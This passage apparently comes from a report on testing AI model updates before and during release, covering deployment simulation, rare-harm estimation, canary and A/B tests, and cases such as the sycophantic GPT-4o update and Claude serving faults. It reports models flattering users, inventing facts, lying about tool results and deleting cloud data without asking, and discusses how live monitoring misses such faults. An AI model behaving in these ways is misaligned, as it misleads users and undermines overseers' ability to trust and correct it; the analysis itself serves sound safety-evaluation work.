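The classifier should use only the user's side of the opening. If it also used the new model's replies, an update that changed the model's style could change which conversations counted as risky. Williams and colleagues suggest using targeted sampling to extend deployment simulation to rarer failures, but have not yet tried it.

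### Harms too rare to appear in any sample

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates anyway, using the small probability a model assigns to a harmful reply even when its actual reply is harmless.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They measure each prompt's probability of producing a particular harmful output and track how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. In many cases the growth follows a regular curve. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter each time, it will be 4.5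 for the riskiest 0.01% and about 3.4 for the riskiest 0.001%, a probability of roughly 1 in 2,400.

The forecasting method was tested on Anthropic's models with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings tested, the figure was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The method uses only the ten highest probabilities, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. It also assumes that future prompts resemble past ones, which fails when people adapt their attacks to the new model.

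Importance sampling estimates the rate of harmful replies to one prompt at a time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, collect replies from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version. If 100 of 500 replies are harmful, and the original model was on average 2,000 times less likely to write them, the estimated rate is (100 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

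On five small open models, these estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. In the same experiments, a single reply to a request was weak evidence of safety. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. With 10,000 random replies per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Wording also mattered a great deal, as one model's estimated probability of a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model rephrased the question.

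An AI company has the access to model weights and the many real conversation openings that this method requires. But Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions and on models that do not reason before answering. The correction multiplies together one ratio per token, so in a long reply a few samples can dominate the estimate. The researchers limit this by having the original model write the rest of a reply after the first part.

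Estimates for still rarer events are less dependable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on tiny models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for a triggering input often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, six steps with a probability of one in ten make one in a million. This method was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The method that overestimated could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily, which matters for safety checks because underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating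 it.

None of these methods can replace comparing the rates of common harms, because their estimates can be off by a factor of ten, which would hide a doubling. They are more useful for judging whether a disastrous reply that has never appeared is likely to appear in a billion messages.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay ends after one reply, so it may miss harms that build up over many turns, as a shadow deployment may. That may be why the forecast for emotional dependence was three times too low for GPT-5.4, although the faulty replay conditions could also have caused the error. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. A simulated user is itself a model, and its behavior differs from that of real people. Replays also lack the requests that people will make only after they learn what the new model can do.

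Tool use also makes conversations harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, websites and other programs whose contents have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools. This second model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to some services. In tests with GPT-5.4, a judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

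The figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the simulation still gave a useful warning. It indicated that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model.

A small canary can at least check the replay's forecasts. In one day, a canary with 100,000 turns would have produced about 320 fabricated facts under GPT-5.4, compared with the forecast of 127, so the operator would have known that something was wrong with the simulation. The check is weaker for rare harms because the simulation's errors differ between categories. Its forecast for misreported tool results was within 5% of the live rate, but its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21.

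## What have live tests at AI companies caught and missed?

AI companies publish little about their live tests. Outsiders learn about them mainly from the companies' accounts of faults that reached users and from system cards, the documents on safety testing that accompany new models. In the three cases with the fullest accounts, pre-release checks missed the fault.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

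OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it started a rollback that took about 24 hours.

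OpenAI had run a small A/B test of the update, and the users in it seemed to like the new model. Offline tests generally looked good too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

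Those signals were misleading because the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as an extra reward in training the update. Flattery can raise those ratings, so it could increase the training reward and also improve the test results.

A larger test would have led to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. Suppose users preferred the new version in 55% of comparisons. The 95% interval would run from about 52% to 58% with 1,000 comparisons, and from 54.7% to 55.3% with 100,000. Neither interval measures sycophancy. If OpenAI had graded replies for sycophancy, a small sample might have been enough to detect the problem. For example, if a hypothetical update doubled the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 10%, grading about 430 replies per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

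OpenAI's early diagnosis also shows a limit of testing one change at a time. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes could all have passed separate canaries, so the combined model needs testing too.

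In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reported preliminary measurements of sycophancy on live traffic, taken from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The score on an offline test fell by a similar amount, 64%. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the live figures may exaggerate the improvement if a similar grader produced them.

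### Three faults in Claude

OpenAI had no metric for the fault in GPT-4o. Anthropic did measure the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025, but three faults in the software that runs the model each affected only part of the traffic.

| Fault | Began | Traffic affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for very long conversations | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
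| Misconfigured servers produced stray foreign characters and errors in code | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug made the software choose words wrongly | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong machines. Complaints rose sharply that day, but engineers did not immediately connect the rise to the change.

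Anthropic says that it usually tries changes on small canary groups first, but it does not say which of these changes it tested that way. A canary comparing two versions of the model would probably have missed the routing fault, because requests for either version could be misrouted. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

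An invented example shows how an average hides a fault of this size. Suppose that 5% of replies normally contain a serious mistake and that the wrong servers raise this to 25%. When 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall rate is

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 25% = 5.16%

Mistakes are five times as common on the affected requests, but the overall mistake rate has risen by only 0.16 percentage points. By the sample-size formula, an operator comparing overall rates with and without the fault would need about 296,000 graded replies in each group. Comparing the two types of server would take about 46 replies from each, and 5,800 requests would include that many misrouted ones. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the overall rate would have been 8.2%, and about 940 replies per group would have been enough without separating the results by server type.

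To make this comparison, the operator has to record which server, type of chip and route handled each reply. It also has to compare similar requests, which here means only short conversations on both types of server, because servers for very long conversations normally receive harder work. Checking many breakdowns raises the risk of false alarms, but correcting for this takes few extra replies here. With 30 breakdowns, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of replies needed from 46 to about 93.

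The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users therefore got many bad replies while others noticed nothing, so their reports conflicted. Counting users with repeated failures would have helped. In the invented example, someone who receives 20 replies has a 0.26% chance of getting five or more with serious mistakes on the right servers and a 59% chance on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of users are stuck on the wrong servers, the share of users with five or more such replies nearly triples, to about 0.7%. About 3,500 users per group, or 71,000 replies, would be enough to detect this increase.

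The other two faults needed different measurements. Thai characters in an answer to an English question are so unusual that counting such answers would reveal the fault. Six in a canary and none in an equally large control group would set off an alarm. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The compiler bug was harder to catch because it was intermittent. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug it had been hiding. This bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and its behavior could change when someone turned on debugging tools. A canary on a few lightly loaded servers might never have triggered it. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4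 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 Anthropic had to disentangle three changes to its coding assistant whose effects users experienced as one general decline.

| Change | In place | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those on the default setting |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | Those that had been idle for over an hour |
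| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Those using the new system prompt |

The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, the combination looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. A before/after comparison around any one date would have been hard to interpret. For example, when Anthropic restored the old reasoning effort on 7 April, the deletion bug was still active, so some users would have seen little improvement. A separate control group for each change would have made it possible to measure each effect on its own.

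Anthropic's tests of the first change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, which the company considered a good trade. The tests detected the drop in intelligence, but the company had set a wider margin for that drop than its users would accept.

The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a ten-minute canary, as in AWS's sample settings, could end before any session started on the new version had been idle that long. The bug also made the system repeatedly reprocess text that it would normally have kept in a cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.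 A longer canary might have revealed the bug by comparing cache use, an ordinary engineering metric, in resumed sessions, before anyone graded an answer.

Anthropic tested the instruction on length for several weeks without finding a regression. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed the 3% drop. Small drops are easy to miss. If a model's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, a comparison using 500 tasks for each version detects the drop only about 17% of the time. If both versions attempt the same 500 tasks and get different results on a tenth of them, the chance rises to about 57%. Tests can also produce false alarms. Someone who removes many lines in turn and checks many evaluations will find some drops by chance. The 3% drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation.

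The soak periods Anthropic later promised suit bugs that take time to appear, and gradual rollouts would keep some users on the old version for comparison. Neither would have helped much with the length instruction unless Anthropic had also run the evaluation that revealed the drop.

### Why quality faults matter for safety comparisons

Both Anthropic cases concern the quality of answers, and the company did not report that either caused harmful replies. But the software that runs a model can also affect how safely it answers. The word-selection problem sometimes excluded the most probable next word. If that word was the start of a refusal, the model could have begun to comply instead. The deletion bug left Claude Code working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, which could be dangerous in an agent that can delete files.

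The same dilution is much worse for a rare harm. Suppose the wrong servers again receive 0.8% of requests and raise the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm from 5 to 25 per 100,000.

| Graded replies needed in each group | Serious mistakes, 5% → 25% | Unsafe replies, 5 → 25 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing overall rates, 0.8% of requests affected | 296,000 | 312 million |
| Comparing overall rates, 16% affected | 940 | 1.0 million |
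| Comparing the two types of server | 46 | 59,000 |

On the hypothetical service with 10 million turns a day, comparing overall rates of harm would take a month of traffic with the fault and another month without it. The wrong servers would produce the 59,000 replies needed for the direct comparison in less than a day. So a company that took weeks to recognise a fault in ordinary quality should not expect to notice an equally limited safety fault from its overall rate of harm.

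### Live safety results in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains an unusually full set of live safety comparisons. OpenAI graded replies during A/B tests of a quick model (Instant) and one that reasons for longer (Thinking), and compared each with its predecessor.

| Subject and model | Offline test | Live test | Statistical confidence in live result |
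|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Low |
| Mental health, Thinking | Better | Slightly better | Low |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | Slightly worse | Worse | Low |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | Slightly worse | Better | High |

The live results on self-harm and suicide showed no change for Instant and an improvement for Thinking, both with low confidence. OpenAI warns that the error bars are wide because such replies are extremely rare and the tests were relatively small. It gives no rates, sample sizes or intervals.

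The offline and live results for Thinking on emotional reliance conflict, but both may be right. The offline test uses very long conversations in which earlier models had already behaved badly, whereas most live conversations are ordinary. A model can get better at avoiding unhealthy attachment in general but worse at repairing it once it has formed. The live average would then look good even if the most vulnerable users were worse off.

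The live results also depend on the choice of control. GPT-5.1 Instant appeared worse on emotional reliance than the October 2025 version of GPT-5, but better than the August version.

The published live results cover only those three subjects. In offline tests, GPT-5.1 Thinking had shown what OpenAI called light regressions in hate and harassment. Williams and colleagues later measured the 3.3-fold rise in hateful replies from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Even a modest live test could have detected that rise if it included a grader for hate.

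Live tests work much better for common behaviour. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of live traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, based on large samples from A/B tests before release. Deception included inventing facts and lying about what a tool returned. About 180 independent replies per group would be enough to detect such a fall, according to the sample-size formula. The graders read the models' reasoning, which may make the GPT-5.2 figure too low. But for this to explain the whole fall, the share of deceptive replies that the graders caught would have had to drop from, say, 90% to 19%.

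Some large regressions did not show up in the live average. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and recorded how often the models answered anyway. When the answer had to follow a strict format, such as a single number, the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. Deception on a set of coding tasks rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. If questions with a missing image and a strict format make up one in a thousand live requests, the increase on those questions adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the live rate, which fell by 6.1 points overall.

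### "No increase" in live tests

In some later releases, live results differed from offline tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on offline self-harm tests, but that live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the difference. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) makes a similar statement about live results for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, although the offline regression it mentions, in emotional reliance, was not statistically significant.

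Offline and live tests disagreed most clearly in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In an offline test where another model plays a user and adapts its messages to the replies, the share of unacceptable replies about self-harm tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The change was statistically significant, but OpenAI again saw no increase in live experiments and again promised to investigate.

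The live result is more reassuring if it covers many replies, but OpenAI did not give the number. Suppose the live rate also tripled, from 5 to 15 per 100,000 turns, and that a large control group established the old rate. An exact test with a 5% limit on false alarms would miss the rise about 65% of the time with 20,000 turns on the new model, but less than 1% of the time with 200,000.

Even a large live test might miss an increase in the model's unsafe replies, because ChatGPT has safeguards that OpenAI's offline tests leave out. Filters may block the additional unsafe replies, or the service may send sensitive conversations to a safer model. Grading the new model's replies before any filter acts on them would show whether the model itself had become less safe. The offline test may also exaggerate the problem, since its simulated users are deliberately difficult. It also compared the August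 model with an unusually strong version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Before its June update, GPT-5.5 Instant had scored only 85.2%, so the August model was still better than the one in use that May.

OpenAI has also knowingly accepted a predicted regression. Before the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, OpenAI used deployment simulation to forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It judged that the absolute rate was still low enough and released the model. On a service with 10 million turns a day, that rise would mean about 2,000 more such replies daily before any filtering.

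Some apparent regressions disappear when people read the flagged replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows the score on hate falling from 94.3% to 86.8%, but OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. Such checks are sensible, but reviewing only the new model's failures can bias the comparison in its favor, because it removes mistaken flags from the new model's results but not from the old model's.

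### Regressions that a canary stopped

None of these live results led OpenAI to withhold a model. The closest case was a possible regression in emotional reliance under GPT-5.1 Instant, which the live test detected with low confidence before OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but because it failed alignment tests, not because of a canary. OpenAI's staff now use some models before other users do. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI requires a period of restricted internal use before Astra models become widely available to staff as coding agents, with monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work.

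Canaries at AI companies may well have stopped many bad updates without the companies reporting it. Companies have little reason to write about an update they quietly withdrew, and they normally publish a system card only when they release a model. They mostly describe faults when so many users have complained that they have to explain what happened. Netflix's engineers did publish faults that their sequential tests caught, but they did so to illustrate a new method.

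This selection makes it impossible to estimate how often canaries succeed. For example, two companies might each test 20 harmful updates. One company's canary stops 15, and users notice two of the other five. The other company's canary stops none, and users again notice only two. If each company publishes accounts of only the two failures that users noticed, outsiders can't tell that one canary caught 75% of the harmful updates and the other caught none.

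## Which harms stay out of reach however carefully the canary is run?

A canary compares two models' replies over a few days of ordinary use. Some harms take longer to develop, and others come from people or situations that are rare in ordinary use. A better grader or more traffic would not reveal them.

### Harms that build up over weeks

A series of replies can change a person over time even if each reply is acceptable. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested for such a change in 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the rest used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

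Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (the typical spread between people), or about 1 percentage point on a yes/no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that studies of open persuasion probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force people into such conversations.

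Detecting a difference between two averages takes about 2 × 7.85 ÷ *d*² people per group, where *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations, with the usual 5% false positive rate and 20% false negative rate. Detecting the open conversation's effect takes about 120 people per group, and detecting the covert conversation's effect takes about 13,600. If the experiment's three groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people. The 95% interval for the covert effect would then run from roughly −0.05 to +0.12, before any adjustment for earlier attitudes. That range rules out an effect close to that of open persuasion, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

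A shorter test is much worse. The table assumes that the covert effect built up evenly.

| Length of test | Shift, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.004 | 870,000 |
| 2 weeks | 0.009 | 217,000 |
| 4 weeks | 0.017 | 54,000 |
| 8 weeks | 0.034 | 13,600 |

The imaginary service's 1% canary has 20,000 users, which would be enough after eight weeks. But the logs don't record attitudes, so the operator would have to survey users. If one in twenty answered, it would have to invite about 270,000 users per group.

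Emotional dependence also takes time to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, to varying degrees. In Britain, 2,028 people each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same period, people became sadder when conversations ended, and those with the relationship-seeking versions finished the month 5.8 points keener on AI companionship. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the effect on their attitude to AI companionship was not detectable a month later.

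A canary lasting a few days would therefore have measured most of the appeal and little of the attachment. It is less clear whether the attachment was harmful. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less, but they found no effect on emotional or social health.

User ratings can even favor the more harmful version of a model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal problems with a flattering version of GPT-4o found it more helpful than a neutral version and felt better after each conversation. They also became less satisfied with their social life, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This measure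 was exploratory, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do damage, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, an operator who relied on thumbs-up ratings would have preferred the flattering version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Software companies have found that short tests usually lead to the right decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Facebook found an exception when it removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than the others, but after two years they were less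 active.

The size of an effect changes more often. On social media, a change to how posts are ranked takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test captures about 28% of the final effect, and detecting that much takes 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect. These findings concern engagement and revenue, so they are only a loose guide to dependence on a chatbot.

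### Keeping a long-term group on the old model

The best available way to detect slow changes is to leave a random group on the old model for months and survey both that group and users of the new model. Without a control group, slow changes are hard to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, found that participants ended up less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

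Such a group usually contains 1–5% of users, according to guidance from Spotify. On the imaginary service, 2% would be 40,000 people, who send 200,000 messages a day. If they had stayed on GPT-5.2 when everyone else moved to GPT-5.4, then at the rates Williams and colleagues measured, they would have received about 18 more replies a day that assisted violent wrongdoing, or about 1,000 over eight weeks. They would also have received about 42 fewer hateful replies a day. The company can't know in advance which group will be better off.

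The old model also occupies hardware. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It retires old models to free capacity for new ones, according to its documentation, and lists researchers' loss of access for comparative studies among the drawbacks of doing so.

Companies now replace models so quickly that a long comparison may outlast the update it was meant to test. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October 2026 and replaced it about seven weeks later. An eight-week test of Argon would have ended up comparing the old model first with Argon and then with its replacement. Sigerson and colleagues describe the problem of separating the effects of such successive changes as unsolved. The combined effect is still worth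 knowing, because it includes small losses that passed successive canaries.

Xu and colleagues are more sceptical of long-term groups, because most of those they had seen ran for a long time without anyone learning anything. They recommend one only where there is good reason to think that users will respond differently over time. Emotional dependence meets that condition, but most changes to a model's coding ability probably don't.

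### Deliberate misuse

Attackers are a tiny share of users. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If each account had been active in only one week, with those weeks spread evenly over the year, a week-long 1% canary would have contained 0.16 of them on average and had an 85% chance of containing none. The 832 are only the cases with enough detail to study, but even with ten times as many attackers, the canary would contain fewer than two on average.

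The attackers who did fall in the canary might not behave as they would later. They may not know they have a new model, and they have had no time to learn what it can do or share methods that work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how misuse had changed since the company's three reports of 2025. Attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations than before, a change that took months.

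The missing rate can't be estimated from published cases either. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic describes them as the most notable examples, not typical ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that only one involved the company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This may be because those models have better safeguards or because attackers had less access to them.

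Adversarial testing before release suits this problem better, because testers play the attacker and search for requests that get past the safeguards. A rate per 100,000 ordinary turns is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, since an attacker chooses the requests and can repeat them. If a method works once in 1,000 attempts, a program that makes 5,000 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who find such a method have shown that the danger exists, whatever its rate in ordinary traffic.

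If a small team of testers spends a few weeks looking for ways to misuse a model and finds none, that is weaker evidence than finding one, because many attackers will have months to try. Companies therefore also restrict access and ban accounts after release. Google, for example, planned to give the cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon to trusted defenders first. That reduces the opportunity for misuse, but the defenders' conversations won't show what attackers would do with the model.

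### Damage that a rollback cannot undo

Rollback works well when the harm stops as soon as the old version returns. Viewers lost a few minutes to the Netflix fault that stopped videos from playing. But as Lonkar points out, restoring an agent's old configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done outside it. Rollback does not recover deleted files or sent payments, or heal someone who was injured by following dangerous advice.

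For the worst of these harms, such as helping with an attack on a hospital, a single case should stop the canary, even if the control group has had one too. Waiting for a difference in rates would allow too much harm, because with equal groups the sequential test for a doubling of the rate needs at least ten harmful replies before it can trigger a rollback.

A canary will usually end before a very rare harm first occurs. Suppose an update causes a disaster once in 100 million turns. On a service with 10 million turns a day, it would cause one every ten days on average after full release. A 1% canary that ran for 47 days would have a 95% chance of producing none, so seeing none would barely help distinguish this update from a harmless one. The methods discussed earlier for extrapolating to rare events can at least suggest whether a risk of this size is plausible.

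Lonkar proposes requirements that no test score can outweigh. For example, an agent may use only approved tools, can't reach most of the network and needs a person's permission for certain actions. Ordinary software or a person should enforce any rule whose violation would be unacceptable, because a trained classifier can make mistakes. Lonkar has not tried the whole scheme on a real agent, but its logic doesn't depend on the statistics, since an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it through that route, whatever its error rate.

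A small canary limits harm to its own users because fewer people receive the bad replies. It offers less protection to people outside the canary. A smaller canary makes a cyberattack planned with the new model less likely on any given day, but an attack that does happen causes the same damage whether the attacker was one of 20,000 users or one of 2 million.

### Abilities the old model did not have

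A control group is informative only if the old model could do the same things. Suppose the old model completes 2% of long jobs on cloud servers and the new one completes 60%, and each deletes something important in one of every 1,000 jobs it completes. Deletions rise from 2 to 60 per 100,000 jobs attempted, but the rate per completed job stays the same. Neither comparison shows whether one deletion per 1,000 completed jobs is acceptable, because nobody had to decide that while the old model almost always failed.

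If the old model could not do a task, its rate of deletions on that task is zero. A limit set 20% above that rate is also zero, and no finite test can show that a rate is exactly zero. The control group may also contain few such requests, since people don't keep asking for work that a model can't do. Sigerson and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary product testing, where short-run measurements can be poor predictors of long-run results for new products and radical changes.

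The operator can instead set an absolute limit before the test. To show with 95% confidence that deletions happen in fewer than one in 1,000 completed jobs, it needs about 3,000 such jobs without a deletion. It could base the limit on the record of human engineers with the same permissions. That comparison isn't randomised, though, and people may give the model easier jobs or check its work less carefully.

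### Customers of hosted models

Many businesses build products on a model that another company runs. A business with 1,000 turns a day would need about 470 days to detect a doubling of harm from 10 to 20 per 100,000 turns, even if it split its traffic equally between two versions. Often it can't split the traffic, because the provider has changed the model or the software around it without a new version name.

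*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write their own rules for accepting an update. The customer sets measurable requirements, then groups its test prompts by the kind of failure that would hurt it, and runs each prompt several times. If any group falls short, the update waits for review. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations.

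The study tested the method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times by hand through the web interface. Code for logins and databases was mostly stable, but output for tasks that required JSON, a standard data format, varied more. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed at processing lists of items, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. A model that scores better overall could still break the product of a customer whose software reads that output automatically.

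Sonnet 4's code for one database function passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the provider made a silent change, but chance could explain the result. If a model passes a given test 90% of the time, it will pass on one day and fail on the next in 9% of cases. Among 25 prompts with that pass rate, about two would do so even if nothing had changed. The researchers acknowledge that identical prompts gave varying results and that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

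A small test suite can detect only large changes. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. About 15 prompts per version would be enough to detect a fall like that. By contrast, a model that breaks a security rule 2% of the time has a 45% chance of completing 40 independent runs without a violation. For rare harms, customers have to rely on the provider, which has enough traffic to measure them and could publish the results.

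### Testing on people who may not know

A canary gives some people a model that may be worse than the one they had, often without telling them. Academic researchers work under stricter rules. The studies by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues both had ethics board approval and participants' informed consent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI and MIT's trial had both too, and that it paid participants $100 for completing it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an experiment in which AI agents covertly tried to persuade Reddit users who had not given informed consent. The experiment ended early after an ethical backlash.

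The main argument for canaries is that the usual alternative, full release, exposes more people. On the imaginary service, an update that raised unsafe replies about self-harm from 5 to 6 per 100,000 would cause about 100 extra unsafe replies a day at full release. With the 10% canary described earlier, it would cause about 51 in total before the rise was detected. Users of a service that changes every few weeks haven't agreed to each change either way, so it would be odd to object to canaries but accept the less cautious practice of full release.

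This argument is strongest when the company has no particular reason to expect harm. If offline tests have already shown a regression in replies about self-harm, the company could fix the model first, so releasing the update to everyone at once is no longer the only alternative to a canary. The Reddit experiment also differs from most canaries because its agents were meant to change people's minds, but that difference may not matter to a user harmed by a bad update.

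A company can ask for consent without ruining the comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study but not which version they had. A company could do the same with volunteers, splitting them at random as described earlier.

Excluding vulnerable people from a canary is difficult. In the earlier example, 1% of traffic accounted for 80% of the harm. If the company could exclude all of that traffic, the harm rate in the rest would be about 1 per 100,000 instead of 5, and detecting a 20% rise would take about five times as many turns. The total number of extra harmful replies would be about the same, because the test needs a fixed number of harmful replies whatever the base rate. The vulnerable users would then receive the update at full release without anyone having tested it on people like them.

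Privacy creates a similar conflict. If users can opt out of having their conversations analyzed, those with the most sensitive problems may be the most likely to do so. If half of the harmful replies occur in the excluded conversations, the operator needs twice as much total traffic to observe the same number, and it learns nothing about the other half.

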